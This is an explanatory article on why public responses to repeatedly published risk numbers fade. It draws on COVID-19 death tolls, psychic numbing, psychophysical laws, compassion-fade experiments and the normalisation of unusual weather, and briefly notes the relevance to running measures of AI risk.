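# Indicator fatigue: how people get used to rising risk numbers

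## What it means for a risk number to lose its effect

A risk indicator is a number, level or symbol published repeatedly to show how large a danger is, such as an epidemic's death toll, the yearly global temperature or a terrorism alert level. Its publishers hope that a worse reading will bring a stronger response, but people often take less notice as the figure climbs or repeats. "Indicator fatigue" is a loose name for this loss of effect. Psychologists attribute it to people's weak feeling for large numbers and their shifting sense of what is normal. Media researchers attribute it to editors' need for something new, and researchers who study warning systems attribute it to the distrust that builds up after false alarms. The problem matters most for dangers that grow slowly. People who want to publish a running measure of the risk from AI now face it, since such a measure might rise for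 years without a sudden jump.

The US count of COVID-19 deaths is a well-documented case of a risk number losing its effect. Pew Research Center's *As COVID-19 hits Trump and White House, slight shift in opinion* gives the share of American adults who said they were following news of the outbreak very closely. The share was 57% in late March 2020, when the country had counted a few thousand deaths at most. It fell to 46% in late April, 39% in early June and 35% in early September. In October, after the count had passed 200,000 and the president had caught the virus, it was 37%. The share of Americans avoiding places such as shops and restaurants also fell, from 84% in April to 53% in September, according to Langer Research's *SEAN COVID 19 Survey Summary* (2020).

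In November the toll passed 250,000. Axios' *Why we're numb to 250,000 coronavirus deaths* blamed numbness and habit, and said most people were doing much less to stop the virus than in spring, "when the number of sick and dead were far lower". The total was lower in spring, but deaths per day were higher in mid-April than in mid-November. How puzzling the public's behaviour looks therefore depends partly on which number you think people should have been watching.

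### Totals, rates and records

| Form of indicator | Example | How it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | Deaths since an epidemic began | Rises or stands still |
| Rate | Deaths per day | Rises and falls |
| Record | Hottest year so far | Appears only when a series passes its old extreme |
| Warning level | Colour-coded alert | Moves in steps that officials decide on |
| Symbol | The Doomsday Clock, whose hands stand nearer midnight as danger grows | Moves when its keepers judge that it should |

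Apart from corrections to the records, a running total of deaths never falls. It keeps rising while an epidemic fades, so a reader who doesn't react to a higher total may not be missing anything. The same number of deaths also adds a smaller percentage as the total grows. A thousand deaths in a day add 1% to a toll of 100,000 but 0.1% to a toll of a million.

The way a number is expressed affects how large a loss seems. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment by Summers and others on how people perceive the death tolls of wars. Participants' sense of magnitude rose much more slowly than the figures when they saw deaths per war, but almost in proportion when they saw the same casualties as deaths per day.

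### Attention, feeling and action

"Response" covers several things that can fade separately. One is attention, meaning what people search for, read and talk about, and what the news media cover. Salience is how strongly something draws attention compared with everything competing for it, so an indicator can lose salience just because something else happened that week.

Researchers measure attention with surveys like Pew's or with data on what people do online. Google Trends, the most common tool, shows what share of searches in a given place and period concerned a topic, on a scale from 0 to 100. It doesn't show how many searches people made or why they made them. *Fluctuation of Public Interest in COVID-19 in the United States* (Husain, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) used it to track searches for the word "coronavirus". The American index stayed below 12 through January and most of February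 2020, and declined over the first three weeks of February. It then jumped to 99 between 9 and 12 March. The top searches on 11 March concerned the actor Tom Hanks, who had tested positive, and the National Basketball Association, which had suspended its games. Officials had not yet reported any US deaths when interest fell in February, so a rising American death toll cannot explain the decline.

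Audience attention can also fall without a drop in coverage. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared four countries and found that Reddit comments and Wikipedia views dropped sharply after an early peak, while news volume and disease incidence stayed high.

Feeling, which includes fear, grief and sympathy, is harder to measure. Researchers usually ask people to rate their feelings, such as how worried, upset or sad they are about a sick child. Action means behaviour and policy, such as staying at home, paying for a vaccine, giving money or passing a law. Some studies use donations as a proxy for compassion, which is convenient but makes it harder to separate feeling from action.

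People can know a death toll without following the news about it closely. In Pew's October survey, 65% of adults correctly picked 200,000 as the approximate US death toll, from options ranging from 50,000 to 500,000. Among those following the outbreak "not too closely" or "not at all closely", 44% still got it right.

In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), the psychologist Paul Slovic proposes that attention and mental images produce feeling, which moves people to help. If he is right, an indicator that loses people's attention should also lose its effect on their feelings and actions. Slovic adds that the account needs more testing, and there is evidence that feeling also affects attention. A Pew survey summarised by YouGov found that 71% of US adults had taken breaks from COVID-19 news and 43% felt emotionally worse because of the news. At least some of them may have taken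 breaks because the news upset them too much.

The 2009 swine flu (H1N1) outbreak does not fit the pattern neatly. In *The dynamics of risk perceptions and precautionary behavior*, Ibuka, Chapman and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,290 US adults between 28 April and 27 May, with a new sample each survey day. As confirmed cases rose over the month, people thought they were slightly more likely to encounter the virus. But fewer were following the news more closely or looking for information, and fewer wanted a vaccine or preventive drugs. Willingness to take medicine if infected did not drop. Newspaper coverage fell from 408 articles on 30 April to 22 on 25 May. Fatigue may not explain the drop in interest, because respondents' estimates of worldwide deaths also fell. They seem to have concluded that the flu was more likely to reach them but less likely to kill, so their lower interest in a vaccine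 was fairly sensible.

### Names for a weaker response

Several terms for fading responses overlap in ordinary use, and it helps to keep them apart, because each carries a claim about the cause.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus through repetition. *Psychic numbing* (INQUIRER.net, 2020) relays an example that Princeton psychologist Elke Weber gave during the pandemic, in which a person in a room with a bad smell eventually stops noticing it. Desensitisation is habituation of an emotional response. For example, someone watching a horror film for the fifth time may follow every scene without flinching.

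Psychic numbing is reduced feeling in response to mass death or danger, and it can occur without repeated exposure. In a passage Slovic quotes, the novelist Barbara Kingsolver imagines a newspaper reader who learns that a hundred people have died, thinks how sad it is, and turns the page to see how the local team did.

A person's reference level is the value they treat as normal and compare new numbers with. Normalisation is the movement of that level towards conditions once thought abnormal. A customer who found five dollars outrageous for a coffee comes to regard it as the usual price, and then complains about six. The customer is as capable of outrage as before, but now judges prices against a higher reference level.

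### From Hiroshima to statistics

The idea of psychic numbing comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. He was in Japan to study young people when he travelled to Hiroshima in April 1962 and found to his surprise that nobody had made a comprehensive psychological study of the survivors in the seventeen years since the atomic bomb. Zwigenberg (2023) recounts in *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"* that American and Japanese investigators had been at work since 1945, but they looked mainly at short-term or physical damage, or wanted their findings for civil defence or the cause of peace. Lifton interviewed seventy-five survivors at length, and the resulting book, *Death in Life*, won a National Book Award in 1969.

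Lifton described numbing as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel" in an interview in Michigan Public's *What survivors of trauma have taught this eminent psychiatrist about hope* (2023). In his view, people who go through extreme trauma either close down or open out, and numbing is the closing down. The critic Alvarez (1970) quotes a passage in which Lifton describes numbing as partly denial ("If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place") and partly protection against total helplessness. The survivor gives up some sense of reality temporarily to avoid losing it permanently.

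Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, recalls that aid workers after the bombings also had to become unfeeling to do their jobs, and sees a parallel in hospital staff overwhelmed by COVID-19 patients. In an interview with The POV, Lifton gave the milder example of a surgeon who has to detach from the patient's pain during a delicate operation. Lifton found the first interviews in Hiroshima shattering, but within days the same horrors had less effect, which made it possible to continue the study. Numbing becomes harmful when it outlasts the emergency and leaves people unable to confront what they went through.

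Lifton then extended the idea from survivors to the general public. *Beyond psychic numbing*, an article in a psychiatric journal, discusses the lesson of Hiroshima and the illusions that sustain preparations for nuclear war, and describes growing public awareness as a source of some hope. Slovic later applied the idea to statistics of genocide and other mass death, which he argues evoke too little feeling to move people to act.

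The meaning of numbing has changed. A rescuer in Hiroshima shut out overwhelming feelings, whereas a newspaper reader on another continent may never have felt much, because a number brings no face or scene to mind. Slovic connects the two by arguing that emotions level off as numbers grow and that this keeps people from being overwhelmed. But in correspondence with INQUIRER.net, Slovic gave several causes of numbing, including that feelings don't add or multiply. Lifton's interviews are good evidence that people shut out feelings, but they provide little evidence of how a distant reader responds to a death toll.

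Researchers have since coined narrower terms for what happens as numbers grow. Psychophysical numbing is the claim that each additional life counts for less as the total gets bigger. Compassion fade means less sympathy or help per victim, or even in total, as the number of victims rises. A person could show either effect on seeing a large number once, whereas habituation requires repetition. People see a published death toll repeatedly as it grows, so it is hard to tell from their reactions whether they are responding to its size or its repetition.

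### When a weaker response is reasonable

A risk number may lose its effect without anything having gone wrong in the audience, despite what terms like "fatigue" suggest. Someone who already expects tomorrow's figure learns nothing from seeing it, and someone whose own danger has dropped has less reason to take precautions.

Research on the pandemic offers both explanations. Searches about COVID-19 dwindled after the first wave, even when infections peaked. *Forecasting and Surveillance of COVID-19 Spread Using Google Trends*, a literature review, suggests that people had by then learned the symptoms and protective measures, and had also grown tired of lockdowns. *Public interest trends for Covid-19 and alignment with the disease trajectory* found that searches followed deaths more closely than cases, and attributes this to people becoming desensitised and also turning to their own perceived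 risk of dying. Search data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Slovic also told INQUIRER.net that people defy health rules partly because they do not feel personally at risk and see the drawbacks more clearly than the benefits.

When the US COVID-19 death toll reached one million in May 2022, people had stopped wearing masks and were eating out. Science News' *COVID-19 has killed a million Americans. Our minds can't comprehend that number* treats this as an example of the human ability to adapt to almost any situation. But most American adults had received a vaccine by then, so eating out was less dangerous for them than in March 2020, when vaccines were available only in trials, even though the death toll had risen.

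People can reasonably pay less attention to a warning that contains nothing new, but they still have reason to act on it. If a bridge has been unsafe for a year, a regular driver learns nothing from today's warning sign but should still take the other road. Dropping the precaution makes sense only if the danger has shrunk, or if the precaution turns out to be more burdensome or less effective than it seemed. When the danger is contagious, the risk to others matters too, because a healthy young person may have little to fear from a virus and still pass it on.

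Telling numbing from discounting is hard with real-world data. Interest in COVID-19 revived for a time when the omicron variant arrived, as one would expect whether people had become habituated and the stimulus changed or were responding sensibly to news. Experiments do better because the researcher controls the facts. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that students gave stronger support to saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. The students could have had good reasons, since scarce clean water might start a riot in a huge camp, or disease might spread back faster there. But when the researchers asked 54 students for their reasons, one mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, several of those seven as a reason to help the larger camp. I don't expect numbers that small to settle the matter, but they make the sensible explanation look weak in this case.

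That experiment varied the size of a number, not how often people had seen it. A similar test of habituation would compare people who face the same danger and know the same facts, and who differ only in how often they have seen the indicator.

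## Why larger numbers add less feeling

Psychologists who study risk usually explain psychophysical numbing by analogy with the senses. A candle that noticeably brightens a dark room makes hardly any difference in a sunlit one. If people perceive deaths roughly this way, the thousandth death in a disaster adds less to their response than the tenth.

### Two laws of perception

The idea goes back to Ernst Weber, who found in the 1830s that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it is at least a fixed percentage of the original. If that percentage were 10% for death tolls, people would notice 10,000 more deaths when the toll was 100,000, but when it was a million, they would notice only an increase of at least 100,000.

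In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

R = k × log N

R is the strength of the response, N is the number and k is a constant that sets the scale. Under this law, doubling N always adds the same amount to R, whether N goes from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens later found that a power function fitted measurements of sensation better:

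R = k × N^b

The exponent b determines how quickly the response flattens. If b is 1, the response is proportional to the number. But b is typically below 1 for loudness, brightness and the value of money. Some studies of brightness estimate b at 0.5, which means a light four times as strong looks only twice as bright.

The usual estimate for deaths comes from the experiment on war casualties by Summers and others, which gave an exponent of 0.32. At that value, doubling the death toll raises the response by about 25%, and a tenfold rise roughly doubles it. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues illustrate the result with a war that kills nine times as many people as another but seems about three times as great. That example fits an exponent of 0.5, whereas at 0.32 the deadlier war would seem only about twice as great, so the response flattens more than their example suggests.

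The table applies both laws to a rising death toll. It sets the felt size of the step from 100,000 to 200,000 at 100 and compares other steps with it.

| Rise in the toll | Power law (b = 0.32) | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 200,000 to 300,000 | 70 | 58 |
| 300,000 to 400,000 | 55 | 42 |
| 900,000 to 1,000,000 | 28 | 15 |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | 125 | 100 |
| 400,000 to 800,000 | 156 | 100 |

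If a death toll rises by 100,000 each year, each increase therefore feels smaller than the last under either law. Once the toll reaches a million, another 100,000 deaths add about a quarter as much feeling as the first increase under the power law, and less than a sixth as much under the logarithmic law.

The laws predict different responses to exponential growth, in which a figure doubles at regular intervals. Under the logarithmic law, each doubling feels like an equal step, so people would experience accelerating growth as a steady climb. Under the power law, each doubling feels like a bigger step than the last, but the response grows much more slowly than the figure itself. The figure has to double a little over three times for the response to double once. The choice of law therefore matters a great deal for an indicator that grows exponentially, but hardly at all for one that grows linearly.

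Both laws are less firmly established for deaths than for light and sound. Participants in the war experiment judged how large each war seemed, which isn't quite the same as how much it upset them. The exponent also rose from 0.32 to 0.99 when they saw casualties as deaths per day, so it can't be a fixed property of the human mind. Researchers have since fitted both curves to Twitter posts about COVID-19 deaths. A rival explanation is that people judge a toll by comparing it with other tolls they remember.

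### The same lives in a larger disaster

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a similar decline in sensitivity into prospect theory, their account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. Applied to lives, the theory implies that cutting a disaster's deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 will seem like a greater achievement than cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues regard this as a mistake in most circumstances, because saving a thousand people is worth the same however many others remain in danger. In three experiments, they tested whether people make this mistake.

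In the refugee-camp experiment, the 54 students compared each camp with a scheme to improve roads or create jobs, rather than with the other camp. The researchers scored their preferences from −6 to 6, with positive scores favouring the refugees. The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large one −0.20, a modest gap on that scale. Most students understood that the two programmes would save the same number of people. When the researchers asked them directly, 44% still said it was better to save lives in the small camp, while 42% had no preference and 14% chose the large one.

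The gap was much wider in the next experiment, in which 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The researchers left out the 17% who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp. The rest rated the plane's benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send it in 93% of the small-camp cases and 59% of the large-camp cases. They also saw slightly more benefit in sending it to a camp that already had most of the clean water it needed, presumably because the plane would meet nearly all of the remaining need.

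In the last experiment, students played the head of a charity and said how many lives a new treatment must save in a year to deserve $10 million. Of the 165 students, 65% required more lives saved when the disease was deadlier. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that had killed 15,000 people the year before, and 100,000 for one that had killed 290,000. But when the same students ranked three treatments with the expected deaths shown side by side, only about 16% ranked them by the proportion of deaths prevented.

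Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. The plane experiment replicated in both attempts. The original refugee-camp experiment did not replicate in any of three attempts, and people instead preferred to save the smaller proportion. Ziano and colleagues call this psychophysical sensitisation, the opposite of numbing.

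These reversals were not trivial. The researchers measured effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation in answers associated with camp size, from 0 to 1, excluding variation due to other factors. The 1997 experiment gave 0.14, and the replications gave 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, all in the opposite direction. The original plane experiment gave 0.55, and its replications gave 0.62 and 0.24.

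Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the split, including how people compare the options, how much they know and how far they put their own country first. The wording may matter too. Every scenario in the plane experiment gave the share of the camp's need that the plane would meet. The plane raised the supply of clean water by 45 percentage points in a small camp and by 2 in a large one. The refugee-camp experiment gave only the number of lives and the size of the camp. The finding that survived replication may therefore come more from the stated percentages than from weaker feeling about large disasters. If so, psychophysical numbing would depend partly on how risk numbers are presented, as the result for deaths per day also suggests.

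### One child or eight

Under both laws, the response grows more slowly as the number rises, but it never falls. Research on compassion fade makes the stronger claim that the total response can shrink as the number of victims grows, perhaps starting with the second victim.

In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) showed Swedish students an appeal for a seven-year-old girl, a nine-year-old boy, or both. The students said they would give an average of 37.7 out of 70 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. The gap was smaller when other students donated real money they had just earned. They gave 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two, a difference that was statistically significant at the usual level only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

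In another experiment, 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight hungry children and could donate real money. Average donations were 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor. The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the cheek muscle used for smiling, which was strongest for one child. Activity in a muscle linked to negative feeling did not fall as the number of children grew, and it didn't predict giving. This suggests that the students gave less because helping felt less pleasant, not because they felt less distress.

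Describing the children as a family removed the effect. In another experiment, students said they would give 20.0 kronor to eight unrelated children but 32.1 to the same eight described as one family, about the same as the 31.8 they offered a single child. The groups were small, with 131 students across five conditions, and the donations were hypothetical. Still, an inability to multiply would not explain the difference, since there were eight children in both cases.

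The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?* (2019) pools results from 95 samples and 13,259 people, which gives a steadier picture than any of these experiments alone. When there were more victims, people were less willing to help and gave less help. They also expected to feel less good about helping a larger group, and thought their help would make less difference. But the size of the group had no significant effect on empathic concern, the feeling for the victims themselves. The name "compassion fade" may therefore be slightly misleading, because people seem to go on caring about the victims while expecting less from their own contribution.

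It can be reasonable to expect a donation to make less difference when more children need help, since twenty kronor will do more for one child than for each of eight. In an experiment with hypothetical donations, Västfjäll and colleagues asked students how likely their money was to make a real difference. The students rated the chance lower for two children than for one, but their feelings about donating, rather than this rating, accounted for the drop in donations.

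People also seem to respond less to larger numbers when they see one appeal at a time, because a number is harder to judge with nothing to compare it to. In *Compassion for all*, Meier analysed the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors see many appeals together, and found that a larger group of victims increased giving. In a study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, students paid more attention to the number of lives saved when they could compare treatments side by side.

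### People who are out of reach

Helping can also feel less worthwhile when people think about those they cannot help. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) named this effect in *Pseudoinefficacy*. They consider this feeling of ineffectiveness an illusion, because the help does as much good as it would if nobody else were in need.

In one experiment, 543 Americans saw a photograph of a child they could help by donating. Some saw that child alone. Others also saw one or six more children and were told explicitly that the donation could not help those children. Participants then rated the "warm glow", or pleasant feeling, they would expect from giving, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 for the child alone, 50.8 with one other child out of reach and 47.1 with six. The effect was less consistent when the donation could help two children. Adding a third who was out of reach slightly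 raised the average among people seeing their first appeal, though the rise was not statistically significant.

These ratings measure how people expect to feel, which may not match what they would do. The researchers measured donations only in an earlier, smaller experiment. Students in that experiment gave 26.5 kronor when their money would go to one named child, and 20.2 when it would go to one of two children and they didn't know which.

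If the effect holds for large numbers, a running total of deaths is poorly suited to encouraging action, because it counts only people who can no longer be helped and leaves out those whom a precaution might still save. However, the experiments involved at most six children who could not be helped, and Västfjäll and colleagues leave open whether thousands of anonymous victims would have a similar effect.

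### Doubts about the single named victim

Much of this research grew out of the identified-victim effect, the tendency to give more to a person with a name and a face than to an anonymous or "statistical" victim. Campaigners have long relied on this effect, and Slovic's explanation of numbing draws on it, but the evidence for it has weakened considerably.

A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of a well-known 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. That replication, by Maier and others, failed, with an estimated effect of .000.

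An influential experiment by Kogut and Ritov also failed to replicate. They had found that people would give more towards treating one identified sick child than towards treating eight, even though the sum needed was the same. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, participants offered about as much for the group as for the single child, whether or not they saw names and pictures. Participants could offer at most five dollars, and many offered all of it, which may have hidden a small difference.

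These failures count against the idea that people help a single identified person most, but they don't show that people respond in proportion to need. Someone who gives three dollars whether there is one child or eight gives far less per child when there are eight, as psychophysical numbing predicts.

### Language in the news

Experiments with invented appeals may tell us little about how people respond to real deaths. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues instead studied 118,278 texts that mentioned a number of deaths. The texts came from the *New York Times* between 1987 and 2007, a wide range of online news sites between 2010 and 2016, and Reddit discussions of politics and world news. A program picked out the number of deaths in each text, then scored the other words using volunteers' ratings of nearly 14,000 English words. The volunteers had rated how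 positive and how intense each word was on nine-point scales.

In both sets of news articles, the language was most negative when the text mentioned between 10 and 99 deaths. Articles that mentioned 1,000 or more deaths were less negative than those that mentioned fewer than ten. Reddit comments showed no such trend. As the number of deaths rose, the language became less intense in all three collections, and expressions of fear and anger declined in most comparisons.

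The changes are tiny. In statistical models that account for the type of event, a thousandfold rise in deaths makes news language 0.02 or 0.03 points more positive on the nine-point scale. A mention of terrorism makes it about 0.08 points more negative. With so many texts, even very small differences are statistically significant.

Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture a writer's emotions directly, and that editorial rules constrain journalists. An article that mentions a million deaths may well be a history of a war or a piece about health policy, and use calmer words for that reason. The trend is absent on Reddit, where people write without editors, which is consistent with that explanation. The word counts are better evidence of what readers encounter than of what writers felt. If reports of the worst disasters use slightly flatter language, readers get a little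 less help in feeling their scale.

### Brain activity and a budget

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, scanned the brain activity of 25 people while showing them 200 short headlines drawn from real events. Each headline gave a cause and the number of people at risk of dying, in Britain or abroad. Two seconds later, the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared. In other trials, the participants risked losing credits that counted as entries in a cash lottery.

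Activity in some brain regions rose with the number of lottery credits at risk. For British lives, it fell as the number grew, and no region showed a rise. For lives abroad, the response was low for one person, higher for groups of 2 to 500, and low again above that. The researchers tested for this pattern after looking at the data, although earlier work had suggested it. The response to lottery credits suggests that the participants had no general difficulty responding to larger figures.

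Other results from the same participants suggest the opposite. In three brain regions linked to empathy for other people's pain, the difference between the response to deaths and the response to survival grew with the number of victims. When participants rated the headlines afterwards, they also felt more negative about those in which more people were affected. So the scans show a weaker response to news of a larger danger, but they don't show that the participants felt less.

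The participants also imagined being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several flood-protection projects. On average they allotted £13,175 to save one person in Britain, but only £7.04 per person to save 10,812. The spending limit made a large drop unavoidable, because £100,000 spread over 10,812 people is only about £9 each. The average of £7.04 was about three-quarters of that maximum.

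Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler reply that spending per person had already fallen to £2,972 for five lives and £721 for 32, when only two or three of the 25 participants had reached the limit. This is a good reply, because anyone who gave £13,175 for one life and kept to that rate would have reached the limit well before 32 lives, and hardly anyone did. Total spending rose by only about 75% between one life and 32. The small-number results therefore support psychophysical numbing, though the sample was small, while the £7 figure reflects the budget more than the participants.

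Total spending kept rising with the number of lives even as the brain response to the headlines declined. The researchers suggest that other mental processes partly make up for the weaker response when people decide how to spend money. Someone who feels little more about 10,000 deaths than about 1,000 can still know that the larger figure calls for more action.

### Size without repetition

Most of these studies, like the refugee-camp experiment, vary size but not repetition. The scanner study mixed its trials so that large numbers came no later, on average, than small ones. This is the right way to isolate the effect of size, but it cannot show habituation. Someone whose response followed a power law exactly would react to a toll of 500,000 just as strongly on the hundredth viewing as on the first.

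Västfjäll and colleagues found a slight effect resembling habituation in their 2014 experiment, which used appeals for one, two or eight children. Donations and feelings were higher in the earlier rounds, with no systematic difference between the group sizes. But the students saw 24 appeals in one sitting, so they may have been bored. Someone who reads a new death toll each morning also has a day to forget the last one.

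## How a recent number becomes the normal one

Under the laws of Fechner and Stevens, the response to a death toll depends only on its size. People may instead have no inner scale for deaths and judge each toll against others they have come across. A toll of 500 would then shock someone who remembers only small accidents more than someone who has lived through a war. If so, repetition also matters, because every number people see becomes part of the comparison for the next one.

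### Judging a death toll by its rank

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that how much a death toll shocks people depends on its rank among the tolls they recall. *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) explains that, in this model, a person recalls a sample of deadly events and compares the new toll with each. The shock is the share of recalled tolls that the new one equals or exceeds.

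Suppose someone in a country with few disasters remembers ten death tolls: 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 45, 150, 1,000 and 20,000. An accident that kills ten people is at least as deadly as four of these, so its shock is 40%. Someone in a country with frequent disasters might remember 5, 20, 150, 400, 1,000, 2,500, 6,000, 20,000, 70,000 and 200,000. For that person, the shock of the same accident is only 10%.

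| New toll | Shock where disasters are rare | Shock where disasters are frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 60% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,010 | 90% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 70% |

Where disasters are rare, a rise from 10 deaths to 20 increases shock by 20 points, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,010 doesn't increase it at all. Shock levels off as tolls grow because most tolls on the list are small. Olivola and Sagara found that real tolls have a similar distribution. They looked at natural and industrial disasters from 2003 to 2007, searched Google's news archive for headlines such as "10 people died", and asked volunteers to recall deadly events. Small tolls greatly outnumbered large ones in all three, although large tolls made up a bigger share of the headlines than of the disasters.

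Olivola and Sagara then changed the distribution of death tolls that people saw and had them choose between certain and uncertain losses of life. Such choices show how sharply the response flattens. For a person who remembers few disasters, 100 certain deaths score 70%. A gamble with even odds of 200 deaths or none scores 40% on average, so it seems much better, although it would kill the same number on average. For a person who remembers many large disasters, the scores are 20% and 15%, so the gamble appeals much less. Participants' choices did change with the tolls they had seen, which a fixed law of perception would not predict.

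The model also implies that responses should differ between countries. Olivola (British Academy Review, 2010) describes a survey in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. The response to deaths flattened more in Japan and the United States, where large disasters are less common. The four countries differ in many other ways, so the experiment is better evidence that remembered tolls cause the differences in response.

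*The Risks We Dread* offers a rival explanation: fear peaks when a danger could kill about as many people as a person knows. In one experiment, participants gave the number of deaths that would produce each of five levels of fear. The median answer was 1 for the lowest level and 100 for the highest, and the median social circle was 77 people. But the rank model could also explain these answers, since 100 deaths is more than most death tolls in the news.

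Under the rank model, if people compare a running total of deaths only with its own earlier readings, each new reading is the highest so far and scores 100%, whether it exceeds the last by one death or by 10,000. A daily rate would lose its effect more easily, because after months with about 1,000 deaths a day, another such day would fall near the middle of the remembered range. However, Olivola and Sagara studied separate disasters, and people may not remember the daily readings of a single epidemic in the same way.

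### Weather that people stop mentioning

Some of the best evidence that people's reference level moves in everyday life comes from their remarks about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues analysed 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million users posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to identify tweets about weather and checked 6,000 tweets by hand.

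The researchers counted the weather tweets in each county each week. They compared that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990, and accounted for rain, cloud, humidity, season and the number of Twitter users. They also examined the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years. If people judged weather by a fixed standard, an unusually cold week would prompt as many extra tweets in a county that had had such cold for years as in one where it was new.

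Unusual cold prompted more tweets at first, but people stopped remarking on it once their county had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row. Remarks about unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise. Including hot places with drier air made the estimated effect of heat smaller and much less certain.

Moore and colleagues estimated, from how quickly remarks about unusual weather faded, that people compare current weather with the weather of two to eight years earlier, and that the period two to four years back matters most. Moore told Popular Science (*Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*) that remarks start to decline after two years of the same unusual weather and that the effect disappears after eight.

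People might stop mentioning unusual temperatures because they have adapted, perhaps by buying an air conditioner or warmer clothes. To test this, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that didn't mention weather. The mood was more negative during unusual cold and humid heat, and this effect persisted after five to ten years of continuous exposure. The researchers conclude that people had come to expect the weather without adapting to it, which is normalisation without desensitisation in the terms used earlier. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research on suicide rates and emergency department visits that also found no adaptation to rising temperatures.

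The mood scores probably reflect physical discomfort more than worry about climate change, so they don't show whether repeated climate warnings lose their emotional effect. The study also compared counties with different weather histories rather than following individuals as they got used to a change. Someone who has stopped tweeting about the heat may still notice it but think friends are tired of hearing about it.

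The Twitter users were not a random sample of Americans. Moore told EcoWatch, in *Do You Remember Normal Weather*, that they were mainly adults between 20 and 50. Media organisations seem to have posted less than 5% of the tweets, too few to explain the result on their own. But news coverage may influence what other people tweet about, and editors may lose interest in repeated heat before their readers do.

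### The arithmetic of a moving reference level

A simplified version of this finding shows why a steady rise is so easy to overlook. Suppose people's reference level is the plain average of the years from two to eight years ago:

felt change in year t = value in year t − average of the values in years t−2 to t−8

Those seven years are, on average, five years in the past. If the temperature rises by 0.025 °C a year, the current year is always 5 × 0.025 = 0.125 °C above the reference level. After 40 years the temperature has risen by 1 °C and after 100 years by 2.5 °C, but the felt change is still 0.125 °C. Moore and colleagues found that the most recent years carry extra weight, which would make the felt change even smaller.

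Other patterns of growth give different results under the same simple average:

| How the indicator moves | How it compares with the reference level |
|---|---|
| Rises by 0.025 °C every year | Always 0.125 °C above |
| Speeds up to 0.05 °C a year and stays at that rate | The gap widens to 0.25 °C over eight years, then stops growing |
| Jumps by 1 °C, then stays level | 1 °C above for two years, then closer each year until the gap closes in the eighth year after the jump |
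| Grows by 10% every year | Always 58% above |
| Doubles every year | Always about 14 times as high |

People find a gradually rising indicator increasingly unusual only while the rise is accelerating. They notice a sudden jump, but eight years later they are fully used to it.

When an indicator grows exponentially, how unusual it feels depends on whether people compare it with the reference level by ratio or by difference. If it grows 10% a year, the ratio never changes, so it would feel equally unusual every year. But the difference grows as fast as the indicator, from about 37 when the indicator is at 100 to about 370 when it reaches 1,000. Fechner's law supports the comparison by ratio. Moore and colleagues studied temperatures, which don't grow exponentially, so their results cannot show which comparison people would make.

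Temperatures also vary from year to year, which can hide a small gap. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated reference level to 40 simulations of the US climate under a high-emissions scenario. Temperatures rose far above the fixed 1981–2010 average over the century, but on average they were only slightly above the moving reference level, and 26% of years were cooler than that level. If the yearly differences from the reference level follow a bell curve, the average year is only about 0.64 standard deviations warmer than the reference level, where a standard deviation measures how much the differences typically vary.

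Nobody can yet know whether people will react this way. The projection assumes they will keep updating their expectations as they did in 2014–2016, even at temperatures they have never experienced. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the body may respond differently to such heat. Climate Central (2019) used the same method to estimate that people in Hartford, Connecticut, and Springfield, Massachusetts, perceived more than half of the winter of 2018–19 as colder than the historical record would suggest. This estimate was also calculated from temperatures, so residents may have felt differently.

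### From weather to beliefs about climate

People can stop remarking on warm weather and still believe that the climate is changing. In a simple test of the connection, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how far local temperatures differed from the moving reference level, even after they accounted for warming since the 1980s. This result, which they call initial, suggests that recent surprises affect beliefs, but people also form views about climate from scientists, politicians and the news.

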